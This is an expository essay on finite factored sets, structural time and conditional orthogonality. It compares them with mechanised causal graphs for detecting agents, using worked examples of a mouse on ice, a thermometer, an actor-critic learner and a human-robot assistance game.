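Garrabrant and colleagues justify calling containment of histories "time" by imagining that the values of the factors become known one after another. Whatever the order, a variable is settled no later than any variable whose history contains its own. The slides for *Finite Factored Sets* apply the definition to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules according to the state of their neighbours. The factors are the starting states of the cells. The history of a cell two steps later is a five-by-five square of starting cells. One cell is strictly before another if it is earlier and near enough for its influence to have arrived, as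 a physicist would expect.

Garrabrant also reads the order as a ranking of concepts. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. Adapting an idea from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, he uses the contrived word "bleen" for a symbol that is either a blue 0 or a green 1. Number and colour then correspond to X and V, and whether the symbol is bleen corresponds to Y. Number and colour come before bleen in the order, which partly formalises the intuition that they are more natural concepts. On this reading "before" means something closer to "more basic", and the mathematics is compatible with both readings.

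### Conditional orthogonality

Independent factors may become dependent once the observer learns something. The history of X given an event is the smallest set of factors that meets two conditions. First, these factors determine X among the worlds in the event. Second, if we combine the values of these factors from one world in the event with the values of all the other factors from another world in the event, the result is also in the event.

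The event that the receiver reads 0 contains the worlds 00 and 10. The factor X alone distinguishes them, so it meets the first condition. But combining the value of X in 00 with the value of V in 10 gives a first bit of 0 and bits that differ. This is the world 01, where the receiver reads 1, so X alone fails the second condition. The history of X given Y = 0 is therefore {X, V}, and so is the history of V, which means that X and V, though orthogonal before, are not orthogonal given Y = 0. A receiver who reads 0 knows that the line flipped the bit if and only if the sender transmitted a 1. Price and weather became dependent in the same way once the sales figure was known.

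According to the slides for *Finite Factored Sets*, conditional history would not be well defined without the second condition. Given Y = 0, either factor X or factor V is enough to determine the first bit. The sets {X} and {V} have no factor in common, so there would be no smallest set that determines it.

Two variables are orthogonal given a third if they are orthogonal given each of its values.

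### Which bit came first

The usual graph method, applied to X and Y alone, tests whether they are independent. They are dependent, so X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or something else may cause both. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) describes the general difficulty that several graphs can imply the same independences, in which case the method returns all of them. Here, a graph with an arrow from Y to X reproduces the table perfectly if Y is 1 with probability 0.38, and X is 1 with probability about 0.63 when Y is 1 and about 0.10 when Y is 0.

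Garrabrant's observer asks a further question, whether X is independent of the parity. Suppose she concludes from the table that X and V are orthogonal and that V is not constant. Write H(X), H(Y) and H(V) for the three histories. The order of the bits follows in three lines:

1. Y and V together determine X, so H(X) lies within H(Y) and H(V) combined. It shares nothing with H(V), so it lies within H(Y).
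2. X and Y together determine V, so by the same argument H(V) lies within H(Y).
3. H(V) contains at least one factor, which is in H(Y) but not in H(X). H(Y) is therefore strictly larger than H(X), and X is strictly before Y.

The argument holds in every factored set in which X and V are orthogonal and V varies, regardless of how many factors there are or what they are. The factors can include ones that nobody has thought of.

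This is a real gain over the graph on two variables, and it comes from being able to consider V without a modeller having to think of adding it. Four worlds have fifteen partitions, including V, and Garrabrant's observer may ask about any of them. If a modeller added V to the graph as a third variable, the standard method would also find the right direction, because X and V would be independent causes of Y. But a modeller who put all fifteen partitions into one graph would have many variables that are functions of others, which the graph cannot handle. An earlier method by Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens, which Garrabrant and colleagues cite, also used independences of this kind, but only for two binary variables.

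The parity test also fails to reveal the order of the bits when the noise depends on the bit sent. Suppose the line flips a 0 with probability 0.1 and a 1 with probability 0.3. The sent bit still causes the received bit, but X and V are now dependent, so the observer can conclude nothing about the order. A factored set for this line would need three factors: the bit sent, what the line would do to a 0, and what it would do to a 1.

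Mayer extends the argument from parity to addition. If one quantity is independent of its sum with another, and this is no coincidence, then the first causes the second, directly or through other variables. His proof assumes that every variable in the underlying causal model has some noise of its own. In the firm's warehouse, for example, remaining stock was L = 200 − S − B, where S is sales and B is breakages, so S + L = 200 − B. If breakages are independent of sales, then S is independent of S + L, and it follows that sales affect stock. A graph containing only S and L would not have been enough to determine the direction of this effect.

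### The fundamental theorem

The three-line argument relies on orthogonality, but the observer sees probabilities. The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets connects the two. It states that two variables are orthogonal given a third exactly when they are conditionally independent given it in every product distribution. A product distribution is one in which the factors are independent, so the probability of each world is the product of the probabilities of its parts.

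One direction is fairly intuitive. If two variables have no factor in common, they are computed from separate independent sources, so they are independent. When we know that an event has occurred, the second condition in the definition of conditional history ensures that the factors in the history remain independent of all the others inside the event.

The converse is harder. If two variables share a factor, then some product distribution makes them dependent. Take X and Y as the factors this time, so that X and the parity V share the factor X. Let a be the probability that X is 1 and b the probability that Y is 1. The probability that X and V are both 1 is a(1 − b). Subtracting the value it would have under independence leaves a(1 − a)(1 − 2b). This is zero only if a is 0 or 1, so X never varies, or if b is one half. X and V are dependent for all other values, and the theorem requires only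 one such distribution.

Garrabrant proves the general case by writing the probability of every event as a polynomial of this kind, in the probabilities of the factors' parts. If two variables are independent in every product distribution, the polynomials on the two sides of the independence equation must be identical. A polynomial breaks down into irreducible pieces in only one way, much as a whole number breaks down into primes, and he shows that each piece corresponds to its own group of factors. If a factor belonged to the histories of both variables, the pieces on the two sides could not match.

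### Orthogonality databases

An observer of a more complicated system can record her findings in an orthogonality database, which consists of two lists of statements of the form "this variable is orthogonal to that one, given a third". The statements in the first list must be true and those in the second must be false. For the two bits, the first list contains "X is orthogonal to V" and the second contains "V is orthogonal to V". Only a constant is orthogonal to itself, so listing the second statement as false means that V varies.

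A model of the database is a factored set together with a function that maps each of its worlds to one the observer can distinguish. Several underlying worlds may look the same to her. If they could not, a system with five distinguishable worlds could have only the trivial factorisation. The observer concludes that one variable is before another if this holds in every model that agrees with both lists.

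Garrabrant gives an example with three bits that needs hidden worlds. In terms of the noisy line, suppose the receiver passes Y on along a second line and someone at the far end reads Z. The database records these facts:

- X is orthogonal to V.
- X and V are each orthogonal to Z given Y.
- Neither X nor V is orthogonal to Z when nothing is given.
- Y does not completely determine Z.

He proves that in every model X is strictly before Y and Y is strictly before Z. Given only X, Y and Z, the graph method could not distinguish a chain from X through Y to Z, the reverse chain, and a structure in which Y is a common cause of X and Z.

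To show that the database is consistent, he constructs a model with three factors: X, V and a third with three values. In our telling, the third factor determines whether the second line always delivers 0, always delivers 1, or copies what it receives. The model has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 underlying worlds, of which the observer can distinguish only eight. If Y and Z are both 0, she can't tell whether the line copied the bit or would have delivered 0 anyway.

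### Fair coins

The theorem is about every product distribution, but the observer has only one, so she may find that X and V are independent by coincidence and wrongly attribute this to orthogonality. Suppose the two bits are separate coin tosses, so that X and Y are the factors. The expression a(1 − a)(1 − 2b) shows that X is independent of the parity whenever the second coin is fair. If the observer enters this independence in her database and runs the three-line argument, she concludes that the first toss came before the second in structural time, although the two tosses are unrelated. If both coins are fair, the parity is independent of each of them.

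Garrabrant and colleagues reply that such an independence disappears as soon as the probabilities shift slightly. They consider two fair coins and then give the first a 51 per cent chance of landing on 0, which they say makes it dependent on the parity. This is a mistake, because with a fair second coin the parity is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first coin shows. Biasing the second coin instead does make the first coin dependent on the parity, so their general point still holds. They support it with a stronger version of the theorem, in which orthogonality follows if the independence holds throughout some region of product distributions, however small, because a polynomial that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere. Coincidental independences therefore occupy a vanishingly thin set. If the bias of a coin came from any smooth distribution, the chance of it being exactly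 one half would be zero.

Researchers who infer causes from graphs make the same kind of assumption, called faithfulness, so it is not a weakness particular to factored sets. It is safe only where nothing pushes the probabilities towards special values. For example, people make coins fair on purpose, and they encrypt messages by combining each bit with a random key bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so that the encrypted text will be independent of the message. Probabilities close to a special value also cause problems, because the dependence is hard to detect. With one fair coin and one 51 per cent coin, the observer would need about 10,000 rounds for the estimated dependence to reach twice its standard error.

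A complete database gives the observer of the two coins some protection against inferring a false order, because it would also record that X is independent of Y. H(X) would then share nothing with H(Y) or H(V), although it must lie within their union. It would have to be empty, which is impossible for a coin that can land either way. No model fits, so the observer learns that something is wrong with her assumptions. She infers the false order only if she tests X against the parity but not against Y.

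Rejecting every model is still a poor way to treat something as common as two fair coins. Orthogonality satisfies a rule called composition, which says that if X is orthogonal to Y and to V separately, it is orthogonal to the pair. Ordinary independence does not, and two fair coins with their parity are the standard counterexample. Garrabrant concedes that his framework has no reasonable way to think about four equally likely worlds. He had hoped to use it to find something like cause and effect among mathematical statements, with probabilities from logical induction, his earlier theory of uncertainty in mathematics. He expects four equally likely cases to come up often there, at least approximately, and regards this as a major obstacle.

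### Open problems

It is not known whether temporal inference is decidable, meaning that some procedure can always determine whether a given order follows from a given database. A computer can search through ever larger models, and if it finds one that fits the database but not the order, the order does not follow. If it has found none so far, a larger model might still be a counterexample. Garrabrant notes that an upper bound on the size of the models that need checking would make the problem decidable. A computer could also search for proofs like the three-line argument, but he does not know whether this can be made efficient.

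Even compiling a complete database takes a lot of computation. Four worlds have 15 partitions, which give 3,375 triples to test. Eight worlds, enough for only three bits, have 4,140 partitions, which give about 71 billion triples, though many of these are redundant.

Some databases are also uninformative, because a system with many hidden factors may show no independences. Garrabrant suggests that time might then be inferred directly from the probabilities. A factored set with n two-part factors has only n adjustable probabilities, while an arbitrary distribution over many worlds has far more, so the distributions the factored set can produce lie on a lower-dimensional surface. With X and V as factors, there are two adjustable probabilities, while the four worlds allow three, so the factored set constrains the distribution. The line that treats 0s and 1s differently has three factors, and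 so as many adjustable probabilities as the four worlds allow, so the idea does not help there.

There has been more progress on infinite sets. Garrabrant conjectured that the theorem holds for infinitely many worlds as long as the number of factors is finite, but doubted that it holds for infinitely many factors. With infinitely many coins, for example, whether all land heads and whether all land tails are variables that both depend on every coin, so they should not be orthogonal. But no choice of biases gives both events a positive probability, so the variables are independent in every product distribution.

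Mayer proves a version of the theorem that covers infinitely many factors and continuous variables, in a paper based on his master's thesis and last revised in April 2025. He fixes one reference distribution and compares it only with distributions that give probability zero to the same events. In the coin example, at least one of the two events then has probability zero, so the corresponding variable is effectively constant and its history is empty. The drawback is that history depends on which events have probability zero. Mayer shows that a history of this type cannot work for all distributions at once, and conjectures that a more general kind would.

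His result does not yet cover continuous time, the application that attracted Garrabrant to infinite sets. Mayer expects the theory to extend to processes that move in separate steps. In a continuous process, though, the probabilities of moving from one moment to another cannot vary independently of each other, and he does not see how to generalise the theory to that case.

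## The same mouse written as a factored set

The noisy line had no agent in it, so we can't use it to compare the two frameworks on agency. To compare them, we need to write the mouse on the ice as a set of worlds with independent factors. Neither Garrabrant nor Kenton and colleagues do this, so the construction below is our own.

The experimenter can change the chance p that the mouse lands where it chose (the slip setting) and the chance q that the cheese is on the right (the cheese setting). Suppose p is either high (0.75) or low (0.25), and q is either high (0.9) or low (0.1). These two settings are the first two factors.

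A world must also determine what happens in one particular round, so there are two noise factors, each with three values. The slip noise m is "always" with probability 0.25, "never" with probability 0.25, and "as set" with probability 0.5. Whatever the setting p, the mouse lands where it chose if m is "always" and on the other side if m is "never". If m is "as set", the mouse lands where it chose when p is high and on the other side when p is low. The probability that the mouse lands where it chose is therefore 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 when p is high and 0.25 when p is low, as required. Likewise, the cheese noise n puts the cheese on the right with probability 0.1, on the left with probability 0.1, and otherwise on the side that the setting q makes more likely.

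This makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 worlds. The mouse's decision rule is to go right if p and q are both high or both low, and otherwise to go left. This is the best rule at all four combinations of settings.

### Four histories

| Variable | What determines it | History |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | whether p and q agree | {p, q} |
| Choice | the rule | {p, q} |
| Position | the choice, p and m | {p, q, m} |
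| Reward | the position, q and n | {p, q, m, n} |

The history of p is {p} and the history of q is {q}, so both settings are strictly before the rule in structural time. The choice is strictly before the position, which is strictly before the reward. Because the mouse chooses before it slips, the arrow from the ice to the decision rule in the mechanised graph seems to run against time. The factored set puts everything in a single order, from settings to rule to position to reward.

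Garrabrant suggests resolving apparent causal loops in much the same way. He writes that an agent's model of the effects of its decision can come before the decision, while the effects themselves come after it. The model and the effects are easy to confuse because they are closely related.

The rule and the choice are the same partition in this model because the mouse observes nothing and never acts at random. If the mouse could smell the cheese, its choice would have a larger history than its rule.

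The order also depends on how we model the noise. Suppose the slip noise had two values instead of three, and reversed the effect of the setting with probability 0.25. The mouse would land where it chose with the same probabilities as before. But the mouse allows for the ice when it chooses, so the slip setting would cancel out. The mouse would land on the right whenever q was high and the noise did not reverse it, or q was low and the noise did. The history of the position would be {q, m}, and the choice would no longer come before the position. If the cheese noise also had two values, neither setting would be in the history of the reward.

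An observer who saw only the probabilities would have trouble telling these models apart. At all four combinations of settings, the mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.70. It lands on the right with probability 0.75 if q is high and 0.25 if q is low, however slippery the ice is. The observer would probably record that the position is orthogonal to the slip setting, and our three-valued model would contradict her database. This independence is a coincidence of the numbers. If the low value of p were 0.4, the mouse would land on the right with probability 0.6 when p was low and q high, compared with 0.75 when both were high. Still, an agent that compensates well for its surroundings tends to produce such coincidences, so assuming they don't occur is riskier for the mouse than for two arbitrary coins.

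### Adaptation as a failure of orthogonality

For Kenton and colleagues, an agent adapts to changes in the effects of its actions. In a factored set, this translates naturally to a decision rule that is not orthogonal to the mechanism of something it affects. Garrabrant calls two variables entangled when they are not orthogonal. The mouse's rule is entangled with the slip setting, because both histories contain p, and with the cheese setting, because both contain q.

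For the rock in the pipe, the rock's size and the pipe's width are separate factors, and the flow of water depends on both. The size has only itself in its history, so it is orthogonal to the width, and the rock is not an agent. This agrees with the mechanised graph, which had no arrow from the pipe to the rock.

Comparing the rule with one setting at a time can miss entanglement in the data. The factored set treats the settings as random, so suppose the experimenter chooses p and q by tossing two fair coins before each long series of rounds. The rule is "right" when the coins agree, so it is "right" half the time for each value of q and for each value of p. If she compared the rule with each setting separately, she would conclude that the mouse ignores both and is no more of an agent than the rock. This is the parity problem from the noisy line, and a careful experimenter would run into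 it because she would use fair coins to randomise her settings.

She can avoid the mistake by using a biased coin. If p is high 60 per cent of the time, the rule is "right" in 60 per cent of the series with q high and 40 per cent of those with q low. She can also compare the rule with q using only the series in which p is high. In those series, the rule is "right" exactly when q is high. Kenton and colleagues' leave-one-out procedure makes this kind of comparison automatically.

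### A stiff mouse in the cold

Entanglement can arise without any adaptation. Suppose cold weather makes the ice slippery and the mouse stiff, and a stiff mouse always turns left while a warm one always turns right. Temperature is now a factor in the histories of both the slip setting and the mouse's rule, so the two are entangled, even though the mouse would turn the same way if somebody put sand on the ice.

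The leave-one-out procedure would avoid this mistake. The experimenter would spread the sand, see that the mouse's rule stayed the same, and draw no arrow. She would make it only if she changed the ice by cooling the room, which is not a clean intervention on the ice.

Requiring the slip setting to come before the rule in structural time does not reliably repair the definition, because its success depends on details unrelated to whether the mouse adapts. It works if sand is a second factor. The history of the slip setting is then {temperature, sand} and the history of the stiff mouse's rule is only {temperature}, so the setting does not come before the rule. But if temperature is the only influence on the ice, and the mouse has moods that also affect which way it turns, the setting does come before the rule and the repair fails.

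### The cutting test as conditional orthogonality

We can imitate Kenton and colleagues' cutting tests with orthogonality given an event, namely that the reward ignores the mouse's position.

The original 36 worlds contain no such event, since in all of them the cheese lies in one of the squares and the mouse has to be there to get it. We have to add a factor k for whether the cheese lies in a square or the experimenter hands it out with a fixed probability wherever the mouse lands. The mouse knows which arrangement applies. When the experimenter hands out the cheese, all rules are equally good, and we assume the mouse then always goes right, following Kenton and colleagues' assumption about ties.

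The adapting mouse's rule is entangled with the slip setting given that the cheese lies in a square. Given that the experimenter hands out the cheese, the rule is constant, so its history is empty and it is orthogonal to everything. The stiff mouse's rule and the ice both still depend on the temperature when she hands out the cheese, so they remain entangled, which shows that this mouse's response to the cold has no purpose.

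This version of the test can still go wrong, because conditioning on an event selects worlds in which it happens, whereas an intervention makes it happen. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese on some cold days and never on warm ones. In the worlds where she hands it out, the temperature is always low, so the stiff mouse's rule and the ice are both constant and therefore orthogonal. In the other worlds, the temperature varies and they are entangled, so the stiff mouse passes as an agent. To prevent this, k must be a factor of its own that nothing else influences. In practice, this means the experimenter must randomise k, which is itself an intervention.

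The test also accepts variables that nobody would call decisions. The mouse's position is entangled with the cheese setting while the cheese lies in a square, because the mouse goes after the cheese. When the experimenter hands the cheese out, the mouse always goes right, and its position depends only on p and m. The position therefore passes the test, as the rule does. Requiring the earliest variable that passes would exclude the position, because the rule comes before it. It would not exclude the variable that records whether p and q are both high and the cheese lies in a square, because that variable also passes and has the same history as the rule. A mechanised graph avoids this problem because the modeller has already said which variables are mechanisms and what each one governs.

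This one event also doesn't show what the mouse wants. When the reward ignores the position, the mouse stops responding to both the ice and the cheese setting. Kenton and colleagues can tell the two apart because they cut each variable off from its children, the variables it directly affects. Position has a child, the reward, and the reward has none. Factored sets have structural time, which is like the relation between ancestors and descendants, but they have no counterpart to parents and children. Garrabrant considers this an advantage for other purposes, because one can always look at a process more closely and find more variables between a supposed parent and its child, as one would need to do in continuous time. It is a disadvantage for finding goals, unless the modeller adds the missing structure by hand.

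### Changing the rule and nothing else

Interventions are also hard to express for a simpler reason. Garrabrant defines a chimera function, which takes two worlds and a set of factors and returns the world that agrees with the first on those factors and with the second on all the others. The definition of conditional history already used this kind of mixing. He suggests thinking of the function as a way to take counterfactuals, in which we start from the second world and change only the chosen factors to match the first.

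In a world where p and q are both high, m is "always" and n is "as set", the mouse goes right, lands on the right and finds the cheese there. If we take q from a world where it is low and keep the other factors, the mouse's rule changes to "left", the cheese moves to the left, and the mouse still gets it. Because the mouse adapts, the swap corresponds to a lasting change that the mouse has had time to learn about.

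Suppose we ask instead what would have happened if the mouse's rule had been "left". The rule is not a factor, so we have to change something in its history. There is more than one way to do so, and the answer depends on which we choose. If we make p low, the mouse goes left and the cheese stays on the right, so the mouse gets nothing. If we make q low, the mouse and the cheese are both on the left, so the mouse gets the cheese.

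Garrabrant calls a partition counterfactable if its value determines the value of every factor in its history. The slip setting, the cheese setting and the pair of them are all counterfactable. The rule is not, because the value "left" does not determine which of the two settings is high.

This is a strong requirement, and he also defines a weaker one. X is counterfactable relative to W if, given X, the factors in the history of X are orthogonal to W. Once we know X, how X came about makes no difference to W. In the noisy line, the received bit Y is not counterfactable, since a 1 could be a 1 that arrived intact or a 0 that the line flipped. But if the receiver passes Y on over a second line, Y is counterfactable relative to the bit Z that arrives at the far end. We can ask what Z would have been if Y had been 0 without saying why Y was 0. Garrabrant thinks this explains why some counterfactuals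 seem clear and others do not.

The mouse's rule isn't counterfactable even relative to the reward. Given that the rule is "right", the settings are either both high or both low. If m is "always" and n is "as set", the mouse lands on the right in either case, but the cheese is on the right only if q is high. The reward still depends on the settings after we have fixed the rule, so the rule's history is not orthogonal to the reward.

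The experimenter wants to know how well a mouse that goes left would do while both settings stay high. The original calculation gives 0.30. But none of the 36 worlds contains such a mouse, because the settings determine the rule in every world. In a mechanised graph, the experimenter can answer the question with a hard intervention on the decision rule, which Kenton and colleagues assume is possible.

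### An override factor

We can restore the intervention by adding an override factor with three values: "none", "left" and "right". If the override is "none", the mouse follows its usual rule, and otherwise the override sets the rule. This makes 108 worlds. The chimera function can now change the override to "left" while keeping p and q high, and in the resulting worlds the mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.30.

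The rule is still not counterfactable, because "left" could come from the override or from the settings. But the override is a factor, so it is counterfactable, and the experimenter can ask her question about it instead.

Kenton and colleagues describe a similar device in the "settable systems" of Halbert White and Karim Chalak (2009). Each variable has an indicator that shows whether its value is a response, which its equation determines, or a setting that somebody has imposed.

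The drawback is that the modeller has to decide in advance which variables somebody might override. Adding separate overrides for the rule, the choice, the position and the reward increases the number of worlds from 36 to 2,916, even without the factor k. More importantly, Garrabrant wanted to do without a list of variables chosen beforehand, and a list of overrides is such a list, although he can still ask about any other partition of the worlds.

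### From a Bayesian network to a factored space

Garrabrant and colleagues give a general way to turn a causal graph into a factored space, so we don't have to invent the noise factors ourselves. It starts from a Bayesian network, which is a graph without loops together with a probability for each value of a variable given the values of its parents. The construction has one factor for each pairing of a variable with a setting of its parents, and the factor's values are the possible values of that variable.

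The mouse can be modelled as a network with arrows from p and q to the choice, from p and the choice to the position, and from q and the position to the reward. Neither p nor q has any parents, so each needs one factor. Each of the other three variables has two parents with two values each, so it needs four factors. For example, one of the choice's four factors determines what the mouse does if p and q are both high, and another determines what it does if p is high and q is low. There are 14 factors in all, each with two values, which gives 16,384 worlds.

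To find out what happens in a world, we first read off p and q. Their values determine which of the four choice factors we look up, the choice and p determine which position factor we look up, and so on down the graph. The factors we do not look up describe what would have happened in other circumstances.

The construction preserves three properties of the graph:

- A probability distribution fits the graph exactly when the factored space is a model of it.
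- Two sets of variables in the graph are d-separated given a third set exactly when they are structurally independent given it, which is the 2024 paper's term for orthogonal.
- One variable is an ancestor of another exactly when it is strictly before it in structural time.

The third property holds because a variable's history consists of its own factors and those of all its ancestors. In this space, the choice's history has six factors, the position's has ten, and the reward's has all fourteen, so the three variables come in the same order as in our 36 worlds.

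This larger space can also express the missing intervention without an override. We take all four choice factors from a world in which each of them is "left" and keep the other ten. The mouse now goes left whatever the settings are, and p and q have not changed. We can impose any other rule by giving the four factors different values. This works because the space contains all sixteen ways a mouse could respond to the two settings, while our smaller set contained only the best one. The chimera function does not use probabilities, so it works even though the optimal mouse gives the other fifteen probability zero.

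The extra worlds change the meaning of orthogonality, though. One of the sixteen mice goes right from habit at every setting. Its choice is statistically independent of p and q, but the history of the choice in the factored space still contains both, because the graph has arrows from p and q to the choice. Entanglement here means only that a mouse could respond to the settings. Whether a particular mouse does respond depends on the probabilities of the four choice factors. The construction therefore translates the arrows a modeller has already drawn without testing whether they are correct.

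The translation can fail in the other direction when a variable is an exact function of others, a problem that Garrabrant and colleagues identified. The mouse's rule is such a variable in our 36 worlds. Given p and q, the rule is constant and therefore independent of the mouse's position. But the graph has an arrow from the rule to the position, so no d-separation corresponds to this independence, and the graph is not faithful. The same is true of any agent whose rule is an exact function of settings in the graph, so long as the rule has effects in the graph.

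The construction does not work for mechanised graphs with loops. In a game where each player's rule depends on the other's, we could not look up either rule without already knowing the other.

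## A thermometer, and an actor with its critic

Somebody chose the three object-level variables in the mouse's graph, and a different choice can change which variable the algorithm labels as the decision and which as the utility. Kenton and colleagues show this with an example in which a designer draws a blueprint, B, and a workshop uses it to build a thermometer, T. A third variable, C, records whether the thermometer's reading is correct. The causal graph is the chain B → T → C, which has the same shape as the mouse's.

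Suppose a thermometer has either a Celsius or a Fahrenheit scale, and its reading counts as correct if it matches the scale that people use. The workshop either builds what the blueprint shows or, under a reversed convention, builds the other kind. A designer who knows which scale people use and which convention the workshop follows draws the blueprint that will get the right thermometer built.

| Scale in use | Workshop's convention | Blueprint | Thermometer |
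|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | as drawn | Celsius | Celsius |
| Celsius | reversed | Fahrenheit | Celsius |
| Fahrenheit | as drawn | Fahrenheit | Fahrenheit |
| Fahrenheit | reversed | Celsius | Fahrenheit |

### Three graphs of one thermometer

The first modeller includes all three variables. The mechanism T̃ is then the workshop's convention, C̃ is the scale in use, and B̃ is the designer's rule for drawing blueprints. Changing either the convention or the scale changes the blueprint, so both T̃ and C̃ have arrows to B̃. Only the arrow from C̃ is terminal. If readings counted as correct at random, regardless of the thermometer, the designer would have no reason to adapt to the workshop's convention, so the arrow from T̃ fails the first cutting test. The blueprint is therefore a decision, correctness is its utility, and the thermometer is a chance variable.

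The second modeller leaves out the blueprint, so the graph is just T → C. When the scale in use changes from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the workshop starts making Fahrenheit thermometers. This gives an arrow C̃ → T̃, which passes both cutting tests, so the thermometer is now a decision with correctness as its utility.

The two graphs are consistent, even though only the second has an arrow from C̃ to T̃, because T̃ is a different object in each. In the first graph, T̃ is the relationship between blueprint and thermometer, which stays the same when people change scales. The second graph has no blueprint, so T̃ is the overall distribution of thermometers that get built. This distribution combines the workshop's convention with the designer's rule, and it changes when the scale does.

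The experiments differ in the same way. With the full graph, the experimenter holds the designer's rule fixed while she changes the scale, so the workshop carries on as before. If the graph omits the blueprint, she has no designer's rule to hold fixed, and the designer can respond to the change.

The third modeller keeps the blueprint and the thermometer but leaves out correctness. T̃ is again the workshop's convention, and the designer still responds to it. The arrow T̃ → B̃ is now terminal, because the thermometer has nothing downstream to be disconnected from. The blueprint is therefore a decision, and the thermometer is the utility.

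| Variables in the graph | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

Kenton and colleagues consider all three results reasonable. Somebody did decide to produce a certain kind of thermometer, and the designer chose a blueprint to get one. In general, when a utility is missing from the graph, the algorithm labels its parents as utilities, and when a decision is missing, it labels its children as decisions.

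*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives some mathematical support for treating the thermometer as a goal. It proposes a score for how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues some utility function than by assuming that it chooses at random. The blueprint affects correctness only through the thermometer, and the paper proves that in such a case the designer scores at least as high for pursuing a kind of thermometer as for pursuing correct readings. An observer who looks only at the thermometer will therefore still see that the designer's choices have a purpose.

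### Two agents or one

Leaving out a variable can also change the number of agents. Kenton and colleagues consider an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses an action, A, and the critic supplies Q, a list of the expected reward for each available action. The action affects the state of the world, S, which determines the reward, R.

In this model, the actor's only goal is to follow the critic's advice, so its utility is Y, the reward the critic predicts for the chosen action. The critic's goal is to predict the actual reward R accurately, so its utility is W = −(R − Y)². Neither agent's utility is R itself.

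Suppose a robot chooses between a red door, which leads to a room worth 3, and a blue door, which leads to a room worth 5. Once the critic has learnt these values, its list is (3, 5), the actor chooses the blue door, and W is 0. Then somebody swaps the rooms. The blue door now yields 3 while the critic still predicts 5, so W falls to −4. After enough trials of both doors, the critic changes its list to (5, 3), and the actor switches to the red door.

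If the experimenter holds the critic's rule fixed at (3, 5), the actor keeps choosing the blue door after the swap. The mechanised graph therefore has an arrow from S̃ to the critic's rule but none from S̃ to the actor's rule. The terminal arrows run from Ỹ to the actor's rule and from W̃ to the critic's rule. No terminal arrow connects these two pairs, so the algorithm reports two agents.

This result corrects the easy mistake of treating the critic as the only agent. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out to the group that one could reasonably draw the same system that way, with the actor as a chance variable. In a graph with one agent, the standard test for an incentive to control a variable as a means to a goal is whether the variable lies on a directed path from the agent's decision to its utility. Neither the state nor the reward lies on such a path from Q to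 W, so a safety researcher would wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence either of them, even though the robot changes doors to reach the better room when the rooms swap.

The algorithm avoids this error by identifying the actor as an agent, but it doesn't supply the correct incentive analysis. The standard test applies only to graphs with one agent. Kenton and colleagues say that graphs with several agents would require a new version of the test that captures the combined influence of the actor and critic.

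They also give a coarser graph, A → S → R, with the action as the decision and the reward as the utility. It has one agent, and the standard test now gives the intuitive answer that this agent has an incentive to control the state and the reward. As with the second thermometer graph, the experimenter no longer holds the missing variable's mechanism fixed. When she swaps the rooms, the critic relearns, but the graph doesn't include it, so the actor's rule appears to respond directly to the swap.

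Kenton and colleagues called this coarse graph accurate but gave no argument for it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* supplies a proof. A coarse model is a valid abstraction of a detailed one if intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and making it in the coarse model. For example, if we swap the rooms, the detailed system chooses the red door once the critic has relearnt, and so does a single agent that maximises reward. The proof shows that the two models agree in this way, and that every intervention on a mechanism in the coarse model corresponds to at least one in the detailed model.

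The reverse does not hold. If an engineer freezes the critic at (3, 5) before the rooms swap, the robot goes through the wrong door, and the coarse graph has no variable to represent the freeze. Predicting the effects of tampering with the critic requires the detailed graph.

Not every group can be described well as a single agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* tests this in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country should pollute. The experimenters changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with a simple utility function. They compared the error of these predictions with the error from assuming that pollution levels would not change.

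| Voting rule | Error when each country is one agent | Error when predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (voters pay for the costs their votes impose on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator (one citizen, picked at random, decides) | 5.077 | 4.645 |

If the voting rule is a random dictator, describing the country as one agent is actively misleading. So whether a country acts like an agent depends on its voting rule, and we can test this by experiment.

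### A human and a robot with one utility

In the assistance game, the algorithm merges two agents even though no variable is missing. The human and the robot each make two decisions, the robot sees what the human has done, and all four decisions affect the utility they share.

Terminal arrows run from this utility's mechanism to all four decision rules, so the algorithm gives the four decisions the same colour. This breaks Assumption 1 of the correctness theorem, because two agents share one cluster. The algorithm in effect counts separate goals, so it finds two agents in one actor-critic program but only one in a human with a robot.

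Kenton and colleagues hope to fix this with a condition called sufficient recall, which an agent meets if its decision rules do not depend on one another in a loop. Suppose the human points left for tea and right for coffee. The best way to point depends on how the robot interprets pointing, and the best interpretation depends on how the human points, so their rules form a loop, which would be a sign that the rules belong to different agents. Kenton and colleagues have not yet worked out a method that uses this condition.

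A safety researcher usually wants to know what happens when the robot misunderstands the human, so she has to represent the two separately. One could still defend the merged graph as a description of a well-coordinated team.

### What depends on the frame

Kenton and colleagues accept that a variable can be classified as a decision, a utility or a chance variable only relative to the other variables in the model. They call the choice of variables a frame. They also admit that their algorithms take the variables as given and do not determine how to choose them.

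Instead they advise that variables should represent things we care about or ways for an agent to influence them. It should be clear how to measure and set each variable and its mechanism. A variable's values should cover all the possibilities without overlapping. No value of one variable should rule out a value of another, which excludes a graph with one variable for the face a die shows and another for whether that face is odd or even.

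*Measuring Goal-Directedness* objects that even a fixed set of variables and arrows does not settle whether the algorithm finds an agent. A modeller can draw the mouse's world as an ordinary causal graph, with the slipperiness of the ice and the odds of the cheese as ordinary variables. The causal structure is the same, but the algorithm finds an agent only if the modeller labels some variables as mechanisms. The paper's own score needs no such labels, though it also depends on which variables the modeller measures. Any policy that never acts at random gets the top score for pursuing its own actions, and a system that pursues something nobody measured may get a low one. The paper therefore recommends reading the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, and a low score does not show that there is no goal.

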